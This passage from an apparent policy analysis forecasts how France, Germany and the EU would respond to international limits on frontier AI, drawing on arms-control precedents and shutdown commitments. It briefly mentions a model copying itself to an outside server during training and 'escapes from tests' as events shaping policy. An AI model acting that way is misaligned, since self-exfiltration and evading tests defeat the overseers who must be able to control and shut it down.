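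The developers, for their part, promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to build mechanisms to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise addresses a possible gap in the AI Act, which may not cover models before their release.

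The declaration would require signatories to be able to stop a model, for example if it began copying itself to an outside server during training. It does not specify what would oblige a company to do so, or who would decide when training could resume. As Stanciuc reports, the declaration contains no shared risk limits, and CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. CeSIA had particular reason to be disappointed because it had helped to organise the 2025 appeal for red lines, which set a deadline of the end of 2026.

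The force of "strict compliance" depends on the standards each country's authorities have set. In the EU, it refers to duties backed by fines. In a country without standards, a developer has nothing to comply with. The declaration does not require such a country to set any, although the signatories agree that a clear and predictable regulatory framework is necessary.

Macron described the risks as real and said that everyone had made commitments on evaluation, alerts and responsibility. This was a considerable change from February 2025, when he had made investment the centre of the Paris summit. The summer's escapes from tests probably did more to change the agenda in that time than any argument did. Mistral also changed its behaviour, signing the same declaration as OpenAI and Anthropic two months after accusing its American rivals of exploiting safety.

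France's absence from the September appeal is hard to explain with confidence. France may have disliked mandatory testing or the idea of an international institution, or it may have preferred to lead its own initiative. The Paris text gives some support to the idea that France wanted to lead, because it names the September appeal among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. But it is more cautious than the appeal about institutions. It mentions only "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and it drops the thresholds at which states would meet.

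Germany's absence from the November list is just as ambiguous. Merz had already signed a text with a more ambitious proposal for international oversight, so aversion to the subject probably doesn't explain it. France and Germany, which had written joint papers in 2017 and 2023, signed different documents on international control of frontier AI.

### Catching up

France returned to promoting AI investment within a month. On 2 December, the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private initiative to advance "sovereign" European AI research. The next day, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that Macron wanted more public and private money for AI to help Europe keep up with the United States and China.

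American companies, by contrast, were asking for strict limits that week. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for them on the same day.

A government can invest in AI and regulate it too, and may reasonably want both a national champion and the power to shut AI systems down. The two aims conflict mainly when regulation would cap or halt frontier development. As long as no European developer is near the frontier, a cap there would barely restrict Europe's own companies. If the new research programme succeeds, European models will approach any cap governments might set, and France would then be limiting a company it had helped fund.

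## How well does weapons diplomacy predict behaviour on frontier AI?

Weapons diplomacy predicts European behaviour on frontier AI fairly well when a deal would constrain European armed forces, and much less well when it would constrain American companies. France and Germany accepted limits on weapons when they had little to lose from them. Applying that pattern to AI requires deciding how much countries that build almost no frontier models would lose from a limit, and Europeans disagree about that.

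### What the two cases have in common

Military value best explained which arms treaties France and Germany joined, and frontier models clearly have military value. A model that finds flaws in software can help an army break into enemy networks or protect its own. Frontier models are also very useful to civilians, though. Hospitals and car makers lost nothing when Germany gave up its cluster munitions, but a cap on AI might hurt them. European governments are therefore probably less willing to accept a cap than their record on arms treaties suggests.

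Exemptions would also be harder to write for frontier AI. The cluster munitions treaty exempted certain French and German shells partly because of the number and weight of their submunitions, which are easy to check. Negotiators could not separate a general-purpose model's military abilities from its other abilities in the same way.

Governments are also reluctant to limit themselves while their rivals stay free. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, argues that one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage, so states may refuse limits unless they trust that others will comply. France and Germany gave up landmines and cluster munitions even though Russia kept both. But an AI model, unlike a cluster bomb, may help to build its successor, so a country competing to build such models has more reason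 to worry about restraining itself alone.

Compliance is difficult to check in both cases, but training a frontier model is easier to detect than making a drone more autonomous. A software update can change the drone and leave nothing for an inspector to see, whereas training the model takes a building full of chips. For example, completing a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take roughly 32,000 chips that each manage 400 trillion useful operations a second, since each would perform about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in that time. Inspectors could find and count that many chips, but they would have more trouble telling whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one for customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers determined cheating, such as by a state that spends billions of dollars on AI and potentially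 billions more on defeating the inspections.

States took more than a decade to agree on even a working characterization of autonomous weapons. They could identify frontier AI by the amount of computation used to train it, as the EU's AI Act does. But Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models would keep improving under a fixed limit.

Definitions can also let a government support a limit that doesn't affect it. In 2017 France described autonomous weapons so narrowly that no existing weapon qualified. A European government could similarly accept a threshold far above any model a European company expects to train.

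Dependence on the United States influenced what France and Germany would accept on cluster munitions, because they expected to fight alongside American forces. That dependence may matter more for AI. On 12 June 2026 Washington cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models, according to the speaker and author Jo Caudron in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*. The interruption was brief, but Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, writes that it made Europe want its own AI more. A government might respond by avoiding strict rules that would annoy Washington, or by building models that Washington can't switch off, in which case it would dislike any cap that stopped it from doing so.

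### Foreign companies and European votes

A weapons ban restrains the governments that sign it. France could withdraw its M26 rockets on its own, but it cannot stop a training run in the United States. Euronews reported that sceptics in the European Parliament made a similar point after Ursula von der Leyen's pledge in September, noting that most leading developers are based outside Europe.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer and so cannot regulate models where companies create them. Such a jurisdiction may still influence how companies deploy their models and what they must prove about them, for example because the companies want to sell in its market. France and Germany roughly fit this description. France's Mistral builds large models but is still trying to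 catch up with the leaders.

For France and Germany, limiting frontier AI therefore mostly means setting conditions that foreign companies must meet to sell in their markets. The nearest parallel among the arms treaties is the nuclear ban, in which Austria, Ireland and Malta outlawed weapons that only other countries had. The nuclear powers ignored them, but AI developers would find the EU harder to ignore because they want to sell to its 450 million customers.

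The EU might hesitate to use that advantage. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that substantial enforcement of the AI Act is unrealistic if the rules become a real burden, because developers would quickly ask the American government for help. He thinks European governments have become more careful about such disputes because they fear retaliation.

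Voting rules also differ. A qualified majority can outvote France or Germany on the AI Act, and usually on signing a treaty whose subject EU market law already covers, although the European Parliament must consent to the treaty. France alone could not keep the EU out of a treaty on model testing. But it could veto a common EU position on military AI, and no treaty could bind its armed forces unless France joined. In Geneva every government has a veto, so the record of those talks probably understates how easily the EU could accept a civilian rule that France or Germany disliked.

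### Does being behind make limits cheaper?

Some people think Europe has little to lose from a limit because others would bear most of the burden. Caudron wants Europe to leave the frontier race and concentrate on using AI well, which takes the most useful models, not necessarily the most powerful. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, likewise think middle powers' best chance is to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Under a cap on training, Europeans could still adopt any model that already existed. Von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

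Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, propose a more drastic version. As Leicht describes it, middle powers would work together to make the superpowers stop, if necessary by threatening critical digital infrastructure. Leicht considers the plan admirably honest but politically impossible, because any member could gain a lot by deserting the others.

Others fear that a limit would make Europe's dependence permanent. An EU envoy said in November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). If that is right, a two-year cap on European training would use up all the remaining time. Leicht argues in a podcast interview, which Tom Reed wrote up, that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. France seems to lean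 the same way. On 2 December it published another "Paris call", for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness.

A cap at the frontier would help European developers catch up in training, because it would stop the leaders first. But if an American company owned twenty times as many chips for serving customers as its European rival, most European businesses would still rent from it, and the US government could still cut off their access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI, but need enough capacity and bargaining power to keep dependence from becoming subordination.

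France has been in a comparable position before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. France had exploded its first atomic bomb only three years earlier and did not yet have a hydrogen bomb, so it refused to join and continued its atmospheric tests until 1974. It signed a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, the year it finished its last series. West Germany, which was not developing a bomb, signed the 1963 treaty within weeks.

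The test ban was a much heavier burden on a country trying to catch up than on one that wasn't. If the same is true of AI, France will probably resist a cap as long as it believes that Mistral or a European research programme can reach the frontier. Its opposition would probably weaken if it loses that hope or if a European company gets there. Germany invests in AI too, but it has no developer as prominent as Mistral, so it may find a cap easier to accept.

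A much weaker Europe might even demand limits. Leicht warns that middle powers could try to halt AI development if they felt threatened enough, and that those with a strong position in the semiconductor supply chain have leverage. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Leicht thinks using this leverage would be economically suicidal, but not unthinkable.

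### What scholars take from arms control

Researchers have often compared AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It excludes works that propose extending existing law to AI-enabled weapons. Many of the 43 discuss an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Others propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium.

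Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead the field, and governments do not agree about the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz cites a more hopeful study of nuclear arms control by Baker, who concluded that the problems of verification might be manageable if inspectors focused on chips and governments prepared the methods early.

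Hatz defends the comparison without denying these differences. The comparison gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, lets them learn from schemes that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These benefits do not depend on the two technologies being very similar, but a forecast does. The 1963 test ban is useful for predicting French behaviour only if the wish to catch up matters as much in AI as it did in nuclear weapons.

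The Baruch Plan of 1946, one of the failed schemes, is especially relevant to Europe. Under it, the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. The French finance minister made much the same complaint about Anthropic's call for a slowdown.

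Finke examined how eight international agreements end, including nuclear treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement. None set out conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had served its purpose. Their provisions on ending mainly covered withdrawal by a single state.

Finke therefore proposes a five-year limit on training computation for China and NATO members, including France and Germany. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This short notice period would make it easier for France to sign the treaty, but also to leave it just as a French company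 approached the limit.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes an annotated draft treaty. It cites earlier agreements as evidence that similar mechanisms are politically and practically feasible, but warns that these precedents don't guarantee success with AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews previous proposals and recommends a conditional treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If so, Europeans would not have to persuade the United States and China to act against their own interests.

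These works are mainly about what an agreement should contain or whether the leading powers could make one work. They are less useful for predicting what France or Germany would do if someone else wrote the treaty.

### Voting, signing and staying in

Different people, often years apart, decide whether a country votes for talks, signs a treaty, ratifies it, complies with it and stays in it. Someone who correctly forecasts one of these decisions can still be wrong about the next.

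A country gives up almost nothing by voting for talks. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Geneva conference failed to agree on a mandate for a binding ban three weeks after 163 countries voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

A government can sign a treaty on its own, but it usually needs parliament's approval to ratify it. France and Germany both ratified the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty in 1998. The United States and China signed it but never ratified it, and it is still not in force.

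Ratifying a treaty does not ensure that a country will comply with it or stay in it. Parties to the Paris Agreement were due to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September. The EU, which clearly supports the agreement, did not submit its plan until November. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and five EU members have left the landmine treaty.

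A government's vote for talks is weak evidence of lasting restraint because several uncertain steps follow it. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 95% chance of voting for talks, a 50% chance of then signing the result, a 90% chance of ratifying what it signs, an 80% chance of complying, and an 80% chance of still being a member ten years later. The chance that it does all five is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 27%.

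### Five possible deals

The table gives estimates of how likely France, Germany and the EU would be to accept each of five deals if it were offered. Accepting means endorsing a declaration or signing a treaty, not complying with it. The percentages are rough judgments, so differences of five or ten points mean little.

| Deal | Closest precedent | France | Germany | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on frontier AI | US-led declaration on military AI (2023) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
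| Treaty on compulsory testing and reporting | Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Cap on training that binds the United States, China and Europe alike | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| Tiered deal in which Europe gives up frontier training and the leaders continue | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Binding limits on military use of frontier AI | Nuclear weapons ban (2017) | 10% | 20% | 5% |

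The safest forecast is that France and Germany will sign a declaration on frontier AI. They have signed many declarations and can usually find wording they like. In 2025 they joined a G7 statement on AI and prosperity that, as Lawfare notes, left out deepfake fraud and AI-powered biological threats. The main risk to the forecast is rivalry over who writes the text, since in the autumn of 2026 each country stayed off a list that the other had joined. The next test may come during Britain's G20 presidency. The forecast would be wrong if most G20 members signed a declaration on frontier AI and France or Germany refused because of its content.

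We can be fairly confident that the EU would support a treaty on testing and reporting. Such a treaty would mostly extend the AI Act's duties to the rest of the world, as the Arms Trade Treaty extended rules that EU members already followed. Germany has already signed an appeal for compulsory testing. France might object to details, but a qualified majority could overrule it. This forecast would be wrong if France and Germany organised a blocking minority against a treaty that required no more than the Act does.

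Enforcement of such a treaty is much less certain, with perhaps no better than an even chance if Washington objected. The Commission's expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic should provide evidence. If the Commission dropped them in return for lower American tariffs, Leicht's doubts would look justified.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent for an equal cap on training. The United States, Russia, China and every EU member joined it, although it lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. Germany accepted this despite its large chemical industry. The estimate for France is lower because France refused to join the 1963 test ban. Confidence in all three estimates is low because Europe has never faced a limit on a technology with so many civilian uses. If the United States and China ratified a cap and France was still outside a year later, the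 forecast for France would be wrong. If France and Germany joined a cap without the United States or China, that would suggest the forecast depends too heavily on what the great powers do.

The tiered deal resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons while the other members gave them up. West Germany, which could rely on American protection and was promised access to civilian nuclear technology under the treaty, signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975. France stayed out until 1992, even though the treaty recognised it as one of the five. Since France took so long to join a treaty that gave it privileged status, it would be unlikely to join an AI treaty that didn't.

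France once accepted a lower limit than its allies. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed it a third of the battleship tonnage of Britain or the United States. But France could still build battleships, and it refused a comparable limit on submarines.

Advocates of a tiered deal would offer something in return. Hatz describes "NPT+", a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues that combines limited proliferation of advanced AI with rules on its use and a share of the benefits. Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to get formal guarantees of access and agree on when either side may suspend the arrangement. Forethought suggests that middle powers use America's need for their help against China to secure their position.

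Europeans would have trouble trusting an American guarantee after the June cut-off. In November, Donald Trump's plan to upgrade a US-led AI alliance also met European resistance (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). France would therefore very probably refuse a tiered deal. This prediction would be wrong if France agreed to give up training above some level in exchange for access. A failure to train a frontier model would not disprove it, because Europe could still try later.

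Limits on military AI would meet the strongest resistance. France refused to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons and helped to keep armed forces out of the AI Act, and the EU would need unanimity to adopt a common position. France might accept narrow rules that matched its existing policy, such as human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a political commitment it made with Britain and the United States in 2022. It might also sign a protocol on autonomous weapons based on the two-tier approach. Neither such rules nor the protocol would restrict the capabilities of the models its armed forces could train or use.

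A treaty on AI testing could still work if it exempted armed forces, but a cap on training would be hard to sustain with the same exemption. A government could move a forbidden training run into a military data centre and call it defence research. The United States and China would probably insist on inspecting such sites in other countries, and France would then have to choose between the cap and the secrecy of its own defence programme. If France let foreign inspectors into its military data centres, it would be going further than its record on autonomous weapons suggests, and the estimates for France, low for military limits and middling for an equal cap, would both need to rise.
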